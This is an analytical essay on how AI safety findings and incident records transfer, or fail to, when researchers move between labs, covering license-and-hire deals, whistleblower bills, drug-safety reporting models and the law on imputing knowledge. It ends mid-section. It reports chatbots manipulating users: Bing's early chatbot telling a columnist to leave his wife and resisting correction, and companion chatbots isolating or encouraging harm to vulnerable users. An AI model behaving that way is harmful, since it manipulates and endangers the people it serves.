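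The proposed US law would help more people like Ines. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, presents the bill as a response to restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements that discourage current and former AI employees from going to the government. The bill would protect someone who reports a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. Such a danger could well include a filter that fails suicidal users.

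Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the bill in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists six cosponsors from both parties. Twenty-two groups have urged the chairman of the Senate's health and labor committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is the bill's referral to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

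### How much secrecy is worth keeping

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety findings secret. Testing is expensive, and a lab may spend less on it if a rival can get the results by hiring one tester. A detailed account of how a filter fails can also help people get past it. Testers may write less candidly if they expect a competitor or a hostile lawyer to quote their doubts out of context.

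California's SB 53 lets AI developers redact parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests because legislators found that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

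On the other hand, secrecy leaves users exposed to faults they don't know about, and labs that unknowingly repeat a failed repair may try it on new users. Companies also have an obvious interest in calling embarrassing findings trade secrets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting a California law on the disclosure of training data, argues that large technology companies act as gatekeepers of information about how their AI systems work and affect the public. The argument applies at least as well to safety tests, which outsiders need to judge whether a product is safe.

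The investment argument is much stronger for keeping methods secret than for keeping dangers secret. A lab that invents a better filter should be able to profit from it, but it is hard to see why a lab should profit from its rivals not knowing that a common fix makes chatbots cold toward suicidal users. The security argument supports limits on who hears about a flaw and when, rather than permanent silence. People who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days.

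Labs could write a similar exception into their confidentiality agreements. It might let a departing researcher tell her new employer that a safeguard had failed, and in what circumstances, without revealing how her old lab built it. Ines could then warn the Birch engineer as soon as he proposed the repair that had failed at Alder.

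## What license-and-hire deals transfer and what they leave behind

A license-and-hire deal can remove the legal obstacle that kept Ines from warning the Birch engineer, because the startup sells the large company permission to use what its former staff know. Microsoft said it licensed technology from Inflection AI, a chatbot startup, in 2024 so that the people it was hiring from Inflection could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. This is according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and one of the most detailed public accounts of such a deal. A former Inflection engineer could presumably tell her new colleagues at Microsoft which safeguards had failed, but nothing in the published terms required her to, or gave Microsoft the records she would need to check her memory.

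### The parts of a deal

Inflection's main product was Pi, a free chatbot that the company designed as a companion and promoted for its emotional intelligence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its cofounders. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, became chief executive of Microsoft AI. He had been frustrated at Google when LaMDA could not launch.

The companies also signed four agreements. Microsoft received a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of signing. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and promised that some of its new hires would give Inflection engineering support for a transition period. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million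 for the license and $30 million for the promise not to sue, and that Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

Inflection kept its companion chatbot, Pi, and ownership of its technology. Microsoft told the regulator that it already had a chatbot and did not want Pi or its users. Under a new chief executive, Inflection turned toward selling AI to businesses, and in August 2024 it announced that it would limit free use of Pi to save computing power. People were still confiding in Pi after nearly everyone who built it had left for Microsoft.

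The table shows who normally ends up with what in a license-and-hire deal, if the contract adds no unusual terms.

| | Large company | Remaining startup |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The right to use them | Ownership, and usually the right to license them to others |
| People | Founders and key researchers | Staff who received no offer or declined it, and new managers |
| Incident records | Only those the contract includes | Complaints, conversation logs and test reports |
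| Safety staff | Those it chooses to hire | Anyone it did not hire |
| Liabilities | Claims about its own conduct | Claims from the product's users, including current lawsuits |

The date in Inflection's license matters for safety because Microsoft licensed what Inflection owned in March 2024, and the published terms did not require Inflection to report anything it learned later. If a fault in the underlying model had harmed a Pi user that May, Microsoft could have gone on using a model with the same fault.

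The support agreement dealt with the opposite problem: Inflection could no longer ask its former engineers how its systems worked. So the lawyers noticed that knowledge was leaving with the staff, and wrote a contract to give Inflection access to some of it. The regulator describes this help as engineering and technical support, but the public version of the decision withholds how long it lasted.

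### How the main deals differ

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | What happened to the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Almost the whole team | Kept Pi and turned to business customers |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Founders and about two-thirds of the staff | Continued with a much smaller team |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a cofounder and some researchers | Cognition AI bought it within days |
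| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder, president and other key staff | Continued as a separate company |
| Google and Hume AI, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Chief executive and about seven engineers | Continued under a new chief executive |

Amazon licensed Adept's models and some of its datasets. Adept, a startup, was building AI agents that operate other software for users. Neither company has said whether the datasets contained records of the agents' mistakes.

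The Windsurf deal split the coding-assistant startup's knowledge between Google and Cognition. Google hired the people it wanted and Cognition acquired what remained, according to Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, three US senators who have criticized these deals. Cognition announced its purchase three days after the Google deal. If Windsurf's assistant had once deleted a customer's files, Cognition would probably now have the complaint, while the engineer who worked out the cause might be at Google. The two companies compete in coding tools, so neither has much reason to help the other find out what happened.

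Groq designs chips for running AI models, so its staff probably know little about how chatbots harm people. But its deal with Nvidia shows how secretive these arrangements are. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) give the price as $20 billion, while Méndez, reporting for Reuters, gives it as $17 billion. The $3 billion difference is more than Google reportedly paid in its Character.AI deal. The two senators asked Nvidia to list every asset and employee it would receive from Groq, but they did not ask about safety records.

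The Hume AI deal is closer to the subject of the Character.AI lawsuits. Hume makes voice software that responds to a speaker's emotions. Wired reported in January 2026 that Hume's chief executive, Alan Cowen, was joining Google DeepMind under a licensing agreement. Cowen's team may well have learned something about how people become attached to a sympathetic voice. Hume still sells its technology to other companies, and what it learns from new customers will stay with Hume unless the agreement covers it.

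Safety staff sometimes move in these deals. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. This was an investment rather than a license, but it moved staff in a similar way. Summer Yue, who had led Scale's research on safety and evaluation, went to Meta as a director of alignment.

None of these companies has announced a term on safety records, and none has published its full contract. The UK regulator's list of the Inflection terms does not include one either, but the public version leaves out so much that such a term could exist. The lack of any mention is better evidence that safety records were a low priority than that the contracts omit them. The companies' announcements describe the technology and the famous new employees, and a buyer that had paid for years of incident reports would have had some reason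 to mention them too.

### When a hired team counts as a business

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" stop being distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so a company that buys some used computers has not acquired one. Microsoft argued that it had bought only separate assets, not an enterprise. Inflection's employees had each resigned to accept an individual offer, no minimum number had to accept, and Inflection remained free to sell its products and license its technology.

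The Competition and Markets Authority looked at what the deal achieved rather than its legal form, asking whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring similar people and licensing similar technology separately on the open market. It decided that Microsoft had, because the team arrived with established projects and "shared know-how and ways of working". AI models become outdated quickly, so a license soon becomes worth little without people who can improve the licensed technology. The regulator concluded that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could be enough to count as acquiring a business, even without a license.

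It nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024. Pi had very few UK users compared with its rivals, who did not see its emotional intelligence as a threat and thought they could copy its features if customers came to value them.

The decision suggests that a team hired together can bring some of its routines along, whereas a single researcher usually leaves them behind. If Inflection's engineers used to review Pi's most troubling conversations together every week, they could start doing the same at Microsoft. But the regulator was interested in product development and gave no example of a safety routine that moved. Its reasoning applies only to merger control and does not make Microsoft liable for anything Inflection did before the deal.

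The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, Foo reported for Reuters, but never reviewed its effects. Seven EU countries had asked for a review but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries cannot refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves (European Commission, 2024).

Some EU countries can call in deals that are too small for automatic review, and the Commission examined Nvidia's purchase of the startup Run:ai after a referral based on such a power. It approved the purchase, but Nvidia is challenging the referral, arguing that the Commission was expanding its powers without new legislation (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). Weil's *Catch Me If You Can Part II* says that the Commission has accepted no referrals of this kind since,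 and that a ruling was expected within months. Olivier Guersent, a senior EU competition official, has argued that merger reviews should treat a company's workforce as an asset, according to PYMNTS.

Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026) explains that US companies must generally notify the government before completing an acquisition worth more than $133.9 million. Companies have usually not reported license-and-hire deals, because nobody formally acquires the startup. In March 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked in its *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* whether to change the rules for deals that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". The agency expects to propose new rules by the end of 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster*, which predicts that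 a final version will take effect in 2028.

US officials can already act against a deal designed to avoid notification. An existing rule requires them to disregard the avoidance device and look at the substance of the transaction, though A&O Shearman notes that they have rarely used the rule. The Justice Department began investigating the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that officials would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. They could seek a fine but are unlikely to undo the deal.

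Competition authorities ask whether the remaining startup can still compete. Merger law does not address the risk that the startup has too few people left to read its users' complaints. Stricter rules could still help unintentionally, because if license-and-hire deals no longer avoided review, some buyers would probably go back to ordinary acquisitions, which normally transfer the safety files as well as the staff.

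### The warning before Bing's chatbot launched

A company that licenses its technology to another can also pass on a warning when nobody changes jobs. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology and used an early version of GPT-4 in the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that June, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing, saying that the model needed more training and that reducing its inaccurate and strange replies could take time.

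Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway. Within ten days it had told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five exchanges, explaining that very long chats could confuse the model.

Microsoft also had its own evidence. In November 2022, a user in India, where the company was testing the chatbot, complained on a Microsoft support forum that it was rude and would not accept correction. So, as with the founders of Character.AI, it is more likely that people at Microsoft knew about the danger and thought the launch was worth it than that the warning got lost.

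Microsoft may have found the warning easier to discount because it came from OpenAI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022, competed with Microsoft's chatbot for the same users, so a Microsoft manager could have suspected that the advice to wait was partly commercial. A test report showing how often the chatbot went wrong, and after how many messages, would have been harder to dismiss than a general caution. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI supplied one.

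OpenAI and Microsoft had also set up a joint board to review the safety of major releases. But Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had run its test in India without waiting for the board's approval.

### How drug companies share reports of harm

Drug companies often license a medicine to a partner that sells it in another country, and regulators have rules and guidelines for sharing reports of harm to patients. A company that holds US approval for a drug must report any serious side effect that is not on the label to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 calendar days, including cases from abroad. Under an international guideline that US, European and Japanese regulators follow, licensing contracts should specify how and how quickly the partners will exchange safety information, and which of them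 will report it. The guideline also recommends involving safety staff in writing the contract from the start.

Suppose a US company has licensed a drug to a partner in Japan, and a doctor in Osaka tells the partner that a patient taking the drug has developed liver failure. The partner first checks that it has the four facts that make a report valid: an identifiable patient, an identifiable person reporting the case, a suspected drug and a harmful event. Their contract might allow the partner five days to send the case to the US company. Staff there look for similar cases, ask the doctor for any missing details and file the report by the deadline. If more cases follow, the company may have to change the label to warn doctors in both countries. The partners also regularly compare lists of the cases they have exchanged, to catch any that were lost.

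People in Osaka can pass on the report without first deciding whether the drug caused the liver failure. This is probably the most useful feature for AI companies to copy, because it is often impossible to say whether a chatbot contributed to one person's suicide, and a company that waits until it is sure may never report anything.

Drug companies do not always follow these rules well. In 2012 European regulators announced that Roche had received about 80,000 reports through a program for US patients, but its drug safety staff had not evaluated whether they described side effects.

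### A safety clause for a licensed model

No US law requires a startup to tell a licensee about harm from a shared model. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the act defines such incidents narrowly, and it does not mention licensees. A contract could fill the gap with terms such as these:

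- At signing, the startup hands over its red-team reports, test sets, serious complaints and a list of repairs that failed, and names someone who can explain each of them.
- Afterward, each company tells the other within 15 days about any serious harm in which the shared model may have played a part, or within 24 hours if someone is still in danger.
- Each report gives the version of the model, the length of the conversation and the safeguards that were running, and removes the user's name and other identifying details.
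- A named person at the receiving company must test its own products for the same fault and write down what the company decided to do and why.
- The duty continues if the startup is sold, and an independent custodian keeps a copy of the records in case it closes.

The fourth term addresses cases like Bing and Roche, in which the company received information but did not change what it did. It is also needed because licensees usually modify the model, and further training may remove a fault or make it worse. The only way to find out is to repeat the test. The receiving company could still launch, but it would have to record its reason.

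The paperwork would be cheap compared with the deals. Suppose it takes three full-time employees for five years, at $300,000 a year each, plus $500,000 to organize the old records. The total would be $5 million, less than 1 percent of what Microsoft reportedly paid in the Inflection deal. Acting on the reports could cost far more if it meant delaying a product.

The startup may have nobody left who can do this work. The large company could pay for new staff, or lend back some of the people it hired, as Microsoft did when Inflection needed engineering help. An engineer who spent one day a week on her old company's incident reports would also keep her knowledge up to date.

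### Why a buyer's lawyers might refuse the files

If a large company receives a red-team report in August and a user dies in December from the same fault, the family's lawyers can use the report to show when the company learned of the danger. A cautious company lawyer may therefore prefer to leave the report with the startup. Taking thousands of files is even riskier, because somebody has to read them, and a warning left unread for a year would look very bad in court.

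Taking the files could also cause problems for the buyer before anyone is hurt. Conversations with a companion chatbot contain intimate details, which users agreed to share with the startup, not with its licensee. Taking more from the startup also makes the deal look more like an acquisition. This second concern is fairly weak in the UK, where the regulator thought that hiring the team could by itself count as an acquisition. It is stronger in the US, where companies rely on the claim that they have bought only a license.

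Drug companies face the first risk too, but they cannot avoid it by declining to collect reports, because the law requires them to. Under the US rule, filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. Two AI companies could put similar wording in a contract, but it would not stop a family that never signed the contract from using a report as evidence. Only a law could do that, so voluntary clauses will probably remain rare, especially for products that have already hurt people.

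If a buyer refuses the files but hires the people who wrote them, those people will still remember at least some of the warnings, and a court may treat what they remember as the buyer's own knowledge.

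## How the law decides what a company knows

Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, and his family sues both the company that released the chatbot and the one that supplied its computing power. The family can bring several claims over the same injury, and what the researchers at each company knew could decide one claim but be irrelevant to another.

### How much each claim depends on knowledge

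The table describes the usual rules in US states, which vary in detail.

| Claim or remedy | What the family must prove about knowledge | Value of showing that a researcher knew |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective design | Nothing | Small |
| Strict liability for failing to warn, in California | Experts knew of the risk or could have known | Moderate |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful company would have known of the risk | High, but not essential |
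| Aiding and abetting | The company actually knew of someone else's wrongdoing | Often decisive |
| Punitive damages, in California | An officer, director or managing agent consciously disregarded the danger | High if the researcher was senior enough |

Under strict product liability, a company must pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it was, so the family would gain little by proving that a founder remembered an old warning. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A company that never tested long conversations can't excuse itself by showing that nobody knew what happened in them, because a jury may decide that it should have tested them. But if the family can prove that someone did know, the family doesn't have to argue about what reasonable testing would have found.

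The claim against the supplier is harder. Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a wrong, and the helper must normally have given substantial help and actually known about the wrong, not just had reason to suspect it. An engineer at the supplier may know that companion chatbots can be dangerous without knowing that this customer is wrongfully harming children. Garcia made this kind of claim against Google, so Google's actual knowledge mattered in her case.

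Whether a company owes punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, depends on the rank of the employee involved. In California, a managing agent ranks high enough, meaning someone with substantial authority over company policy. A junior tester would not qualify, but a founder who returned to run a product might.

### The rule of imputation and its exceptions

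Section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency contains the general US rule on imputation. A judge applying it to a researcher would ask:

1. Is she the company's agent? Employees are, and so are founders who run the company. An investor or licensee usually isn't.
2. Does she know the fact, or have reason to know it?
3. Is the fact material to her duties at the company?
4. Was she acting against the company's interests?
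5. Does she owe someone else a duty not to tell the company?

The judge treats the company as having notice of the fact if the first three answers are yes and the last two are no.

DeMott explains "reason to know" with the example of an estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a house, suspects termites and doesn't investigate. Her client, the seller, has reason to know about the termites because she does. If she had never visited the house, she would have no knowledge to impute to him. He might still be liable, but only if he had a duty to have the house inspected. Similarly, a tester who reads three alarming transcripts and stops reading gives her company reason to know of a danger. A company that employs no testers may be negligent, but it doesn't gain knowledge by imputation.

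The law imputes knowledge only from the agent to the company, so a researcher who leaves a lab brings her new employer what she personally knew, not everything in the old lab's files.

The rule can be harsh, because a company that chooses its staff carefully and trains them to report problems may still be held responsible for something one of them kept quiet about. DeMott defends the rule because employees often sense that their managers would rather not hear bad news, and an outsider can rarely prove that they had this understanding. If the law treated companies as knowing only what their senior managers were told, companies would have a reason to keep bad news from those managers.

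The exception for agents who act against the company is narrow. The Ninth Circuit's *Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction, limits it to an agent acting "solely" for his own purposes or someone else's. A tester who hides a result because a rival has bribed her would probably qualify, but a manager who hides one to protect his launch bonus would not, because he is still trying to launch the company's product and the company created the bonus. Even where the exception applies, the company can lose its protection if it knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did.

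### When a duty of confidentiality blocks imputation

The exception for facts that an agent must keep from the company matters much more when researchers change jobs. DeMott's example is a lawyer who learns one client's secret and can't lawfully tell another client, so courts don't treat the second client as knowing it. A North Carolina court similarly refused to treat an employer as knowing what a company doctor had learned in confidence from employees who were his patients.

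A researcher who changes labs is generally still bound by the duty of confidentiality in the American Law Institute's rules, and usually by her old contract too. If a safety finding from her old lab is confidential, she can't lawfully share it with her new employer, and a court may well decide that the new employer doesn't know it.

An agreement that stops a researcher from passing on a warning may therefore also protect the new employer, which can argue that it didn't know about the danger. Since the agreement also keeps the old lab's secret, neither company has much reason to loosen it. If labs let departing researchers warn their new employers about failed safeguards, those employers would learn about more dangers but would also be liable more often for ignoring them.

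The exception covers only confidential facts, so a researcher's new employer can't use it to deny knowing about a danger that her old lab described in a published paper. It also doesn't apply if the old employer agrees to let her speak, so a release like the one Inflection gave Microsoft weakens any later argument that the new employer didn't know what its new staff had learned. No court appears to have ruled on how the exception applies to an AI safety finding.

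### What a new hire already knows

According to DeMott, most US courts treat a company as knowing what its agent knows, wherever and whenever she learned it, as long as the knowledge is material to her present job and not confidential. Companies often hire people for what they learned elsewhere, so it would be odd to ignore that knowledge when it becomes inconvenient. But some courts have taken a narrower view. In 1998 an Alabama court declined to impute knowledge that an agent had gained before and outside the job, and in 1995 a Minnesota court required proof that the agent had gained the knowledge at work. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) also describes the doctrine as covering knowledge acquired in the course of the agency relationship.

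The new hire must also still remember the fact. In an 1889 New York case, an attorney had handled so many mortgages that he had probably forgotten an earlier one, so the court refused to treat a later client as knowing about it. Some courts presume that an agent remembers what she learned recently, while others make the injured party prove it. DeMott prefers the presumption because people find it convenient to forget bad facts after something has gone wrong.

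Patent law is a close comparison, because engineers often join their old employer's competitors. A company that makes or sells a patented invention without permission is liable even if it has never heard of the patent. But a company that induces someone else to infringe is liable only if it knew of the patent, so courts have had to decide whether a new hire's knowledge counts as the company's.

In *Lifetime Industries, Inc. v. Trim-Lok, Inc.* (Federal Circuit, 2017), Lifetime owned a patent on a seal for recreational vehicles with slide-out rooms. It alleged that two of its engineers left in spring 2013 and joined Trim-Lok within a month. That June, a Lifetime representative found a Trim-Lok seal of the patented type on a vehicle at another manufacturer's factory. Trim-Lok had allegedly never made or sold such seals before. The court let the case continue because it was plausible that Trim-Lok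 had learned of the patent from the engineers, but it did not decide whether Trim-Lok actually knew. Trim-Lok argued that the engineers could have used their knowledge to avoid infringing, which might have been a good defense at trial.

*Lifetime* is of limited help to the families of injured users because it concerned knowledge of a patent. Patents are public, so the engineers had no duty to keep this one secret and the court had no reason to consider the confidentiality exception. Founders may have a duty to keep an unpublished red-team finding secret, in which case the exception could apply. The decision therefore better supports treating a startup as knowing about a published danger that its founders had read about or helped to describe than one recorded only in an unpublished finding.

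Courts expect more than a loose connection between an employee and a fact. In October 2025, a federal judge in Delaware dismissed a claim that Abbott, a healthcare company, had willfully infringed patents. The plaintiff had alleged that Abbott employees attended a 2016 presentation on a related subject, and had pointed to an online article describing the patents in a publication Abbott subscribed to. The judge did not think either showed knowledge, the litigation blog IP/DE (2025) reported. By the same reasoning, showing that a chatbot developer once attended a talk on AI safety would not prove much about what his company knew.

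An employee's role can matter too. Under a rule called assignor estoppel, an inventor who has sold a patent usually can't argue later that it is invalid, and sometimes his new employer can't either. The Federal Circuit's *MAG Aerospace Industries, Inc. v. B/E Aerospace, Inc.* (2016) applied the rule to a company that had hired one of the inventors. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court in *MGE v. Zund* refused to apply it because nothing suggested that the hired inventor had contributed to the decision to start infringing. These cases are about who may challenge a patent, not about imputed knowledge, but a court deciding whether what a new hire remembered was material to her job would probably also consider whether she helped design the product.

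### Adding up what different employees know

An engineer might know that her company's safety filter fails in very long chats, while an analyst in another department knows that thousands of thirteen-year-olds have such chats every night. Neither knows what the other knows. The company knows that children are using a chatbot without a working filter only if a court combines the two employees' knowledge; otherwise, it knows two separate facts.

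The best-known decision in favor of combining employees' knowledge is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a single teller several smaller checks at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size to the government but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The jury acquitted the customer and two head tellers but convicted the bank.

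The appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and shouldn't escape responsibility just because no single employee knew everything relevant. Besides knowledge, a conviction required the jury to find that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. According to testimony, a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and chose not to report one because the man was "a good customer". The prosecution could therefore have relied on that teller's knowledge alone to argue that the bank knew.

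The D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected a similar instruction in a case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material while working with businesses that had an interest in the outcome. The government sued it under the False Claims Act, which punishes contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. The trial judge told jurors to pool what all the employees knew. The jury found against SAIC, and the damages and penalties came to about $6.5 million.

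The D.C. Circuit threw out that part of the verdict. Under the instruction, SAIC could have been liable even if no single employee knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court thought this would punish a communication failure as though it were fraud. It left the breach of contract finding in place.

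The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The First Circuit allowed the jury to combine facts but still required willful wrongdoing by an employee or flagrant indifference by the bank. The D.C. Circuit objected to using combined facts as a substitute for a guilty state of mind. It had already said, in a 1996 case against Air France, that several employees' careless acts do not add up to wrongful intent. Comments in the Restatement support attributing agents' collective knowledge to their organizations, but they don't settle what a particular statute or claim requires.

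Neither approach rewards a company for deliberately keeping its staff ignorant. The D.C. Circuit said that a contractor's structure could help prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if it prevented the contractor from learning the truth. In the chatbot example, the family would have a much stronger case if managers had forbidden the engineer and the analyst from sharing what they knew. If the two had just never met, the family might do better with a negligence claim, since a careful company would probably have arranged for them to talk.

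### After people leave, and files that nobody reads

The law still attributes to a company what its employees knew at the time of an injury, even if they have since left. In the Bank of New England case, the two head tellers had left by the time of the indictment, but the First Circuit still relied on what they had known when the customer made his withdrawals. The court didn't discuss their departure, probably because they still worked at the bank at the time that mattered.

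The law is less clear when the injury comes after the last person who knew of the danger has left. A family could argue that the company had already gained the knowledge and had a chance to act on it, and that otherwise a company could shed knowledge by letting people go. The company could reply that imputation depends on an agent, and no current agent knows of the danger. DeMott's account of forgetting partly supports the company, because courts don't charge a principal with something its agent has forgotten by the time she acts. Section 5.03 doesn't mention people who have left. The family's argument is more persuasive if the warning reached someone who could have stopped the product, because the company then made its choice while it still knew of the danger.

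Written records often make this argument unnecessary. The First Circuit cited a memo to branch managers and head tellers, a branch manual and the instructions on the back of the reporting form as evidence of the bank's knowledge, without asking who had read each one. In patent cases, as Klarquist's *Patent Defenses* notes, a jury may infer that a company knew of a patent from circumstantial evidence, such as a copy in the company's possession.

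Sometimes nobody needs to have read the document. In *Dye v. Tamko*, a case noted by the American Law Institute (2018), the Eleventh Circuit held that homeowners had agreed to terms printed on packages of shingles that their roofers had opened. DeMott also distinguishes knowledge from a formal notification, which takes effect when it reaches an agent with authority to receive it, even if that person never passes it on. A parent who writes to a company's complaints address has a good argument that the company received notice, even if nobody reads the complaint.

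An internal report that nobody opened is weaker evidence of what a company knew. It may show that the company should have known, which is enough for negligence, but a claim that requires actual knowledge needs proof that someone received the report or understood what it described.

A lawsuit can also give a company notice, though usually too late to help the person who brings it. IPWatchdog's *Analyzing Inari Medical* (2025) describes a Delaware judge's ruling that a complaint can't supply the knowledge needed to prove willful patent infringement in the same lawsuit. The judge accepted that it could do so in a later lawsuit. Another judge in the same district had taken a different view of whether it could do so in the same one. In a chatbot case, a complaint about one death couldn't show what the company knew before that death, but it would help the family of a user who died the following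 year.

### How English law differs

English courts have paid more attention than US courts to where an agent learned something. In an 1884 case that DeMott describes, a company's secretary learned at a relative's funeral that someone else had a claim on some of the company's shares. The court held that the company didn't know, because he wasn't representing it at the funeral. Most US courts would instead ask whether the fact was material to his job. DeMott doubts that a modern English court would apply the old rule so broadly, especially if someone had relied on a false statement by the company.

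In *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, said that whose knowledge counts as the company's depends on the purpose of the law in question. New Zealand required investors to disclose large shareholdings once they knew they had them. Two managers at an investment company had secretly bought such a holding. The judges decided that the company knew as soon as the manager with authority to buy the shares did, since otherwise it could avoid the rule by not supervising him. English courts often follow this approach, so under a product safety rule, the knowledge of a founder who controls a startup's product may well count as the startup's, even though an ordinary employee's wouldn't.

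English judges are also reluctant to find dishonesty by combining the knowledge of people who were each innocent. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent made misleading statements about a bungalow without knowing of its defects, while the owner knew of the defects but not what the agent was saying. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's statements.

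### One researcher and three companies

Leila, a hypothetical researcher, has a career much like Shazeer's. In 2021 she works on a chatbot at lab A, where a colleague tells her about an unpublished test in which the chatbot urged lonely users to stop seeing their friends. The test report is on A's server. In 2022 she founds startup B and releases a companion app. In 2023 parents complain to B that its chatbot is isolating their children. She returns to A in 2024 through a license-and-hire deal and works on its consumer chatbot. In 2026 she joins lab C to run a similar product. The table shows what a US court would probably say each company knew.

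| Date | Lab A | Startup B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Knows the test result | Does not exist | Knows neither fact |
| 2022–2023 | Still knows the result, but not the complaints | Unsettled for the result; knows the complaints from 2023 | Knows neither fact |
| 2024 | Knows the result, and probably the complaints if the deal lets Leila share them | Still knows the complaints | Knows neither fact |
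| 2026 | Knows the result; unsettled for the complaints if she never wrote them down | Still knows the complaints | Probably knows neither fact |

The hardest question in 2022 is whether B knows about A's test. Leila remembers it, and it is plainly material to running a companion app, but she owes A a duty to keep it confidential. A family suing B could argue that the confidentiality exception is for employees who can't pass a fact on, and that Leila doesn't need to tell anyone because she makes the decisions herself. B could reply that her duty also forbids her to use the information. A court could reasonably accept either argument. The family may be able to avoid this question by showing that published research described the same danger, or that reasonable testing at B would have found it.

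A does not learn about the complaints in 2023 merely because Leila used to work there. She is no longer its agent, and B isn't its agent either unless A has agreed to let B act for it and has the right to control what B does. In most US courts, though, it doesn't matter where an agent learns something. If Leila tells a friend on A's chatbot team about the complaints over dinner, A may then know about them, unless the friend has a duty to keep them secret.

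If the deal under which Leila returns to A in 2024 includes B releasing her from confidentiality, what she remembers of the complaints probably counts as A's knowledge, because the complaints are material to her work on A's consumer chatbot. Whatever the terms, her return doesn't change what A knew in 2023, so it can't by itself prove that A knowingly helped B harm anyone that year.

In 2026 Leila owes duties of confidentiality to A and perhaps to B, since B's permission to talk to A may not extend to C. C can therefore argue that it knows neither the test result nor the complaints, although a jury could still find it negligent for failing to test for such a well-known danger. A may argue that it stopped knowing about the complaints when she left. But a family suing A could obtain the complaints from B and ask Leila under oath whom she told at A.

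## What the Garcia ruling said about Google's knowledge

In Megan Garcia's lawsuit, Google was in much the same position as lab A in Leila's story. On May 21, 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Garcia go ahead with most of her case, including a claim that could succeed only if Google had actually known that Character.AI was dangerous. Judge Anne Conway thought it plausible that Google had known, based on Google's own research rather than anything the returning founders remembered.

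### What the judge had to decide

Google, Character.AI and the founders had asked Conway to dismiss the lawsuit at an early stage, so she had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they supported a plausible claim. She therefore made no finding that Google knew anything. She also didn't have to accept a bare conclusion, such as that Google must have known, unless other alleged facts supported it.

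Google objected that Garcia's complaint lumped all the defendants together. Conway conceded that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but thought each defendant could tell what Garcia accused it of. In the part of the ruling on negligence, she found the complaint "replete with allegations that Defendants were aware of the inherent risks", without separating what Google knew from what the startup or its founders knew.

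Garcia could use product liability law only if Character.AI was a product. Conway decided that it was, as far as the claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas its characters expressed. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' replies as speech. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the replies were speech "at this stage", which left the question open. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project went further in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), announcing that the replies "are not protected speech".

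### Google as a supplier of parts

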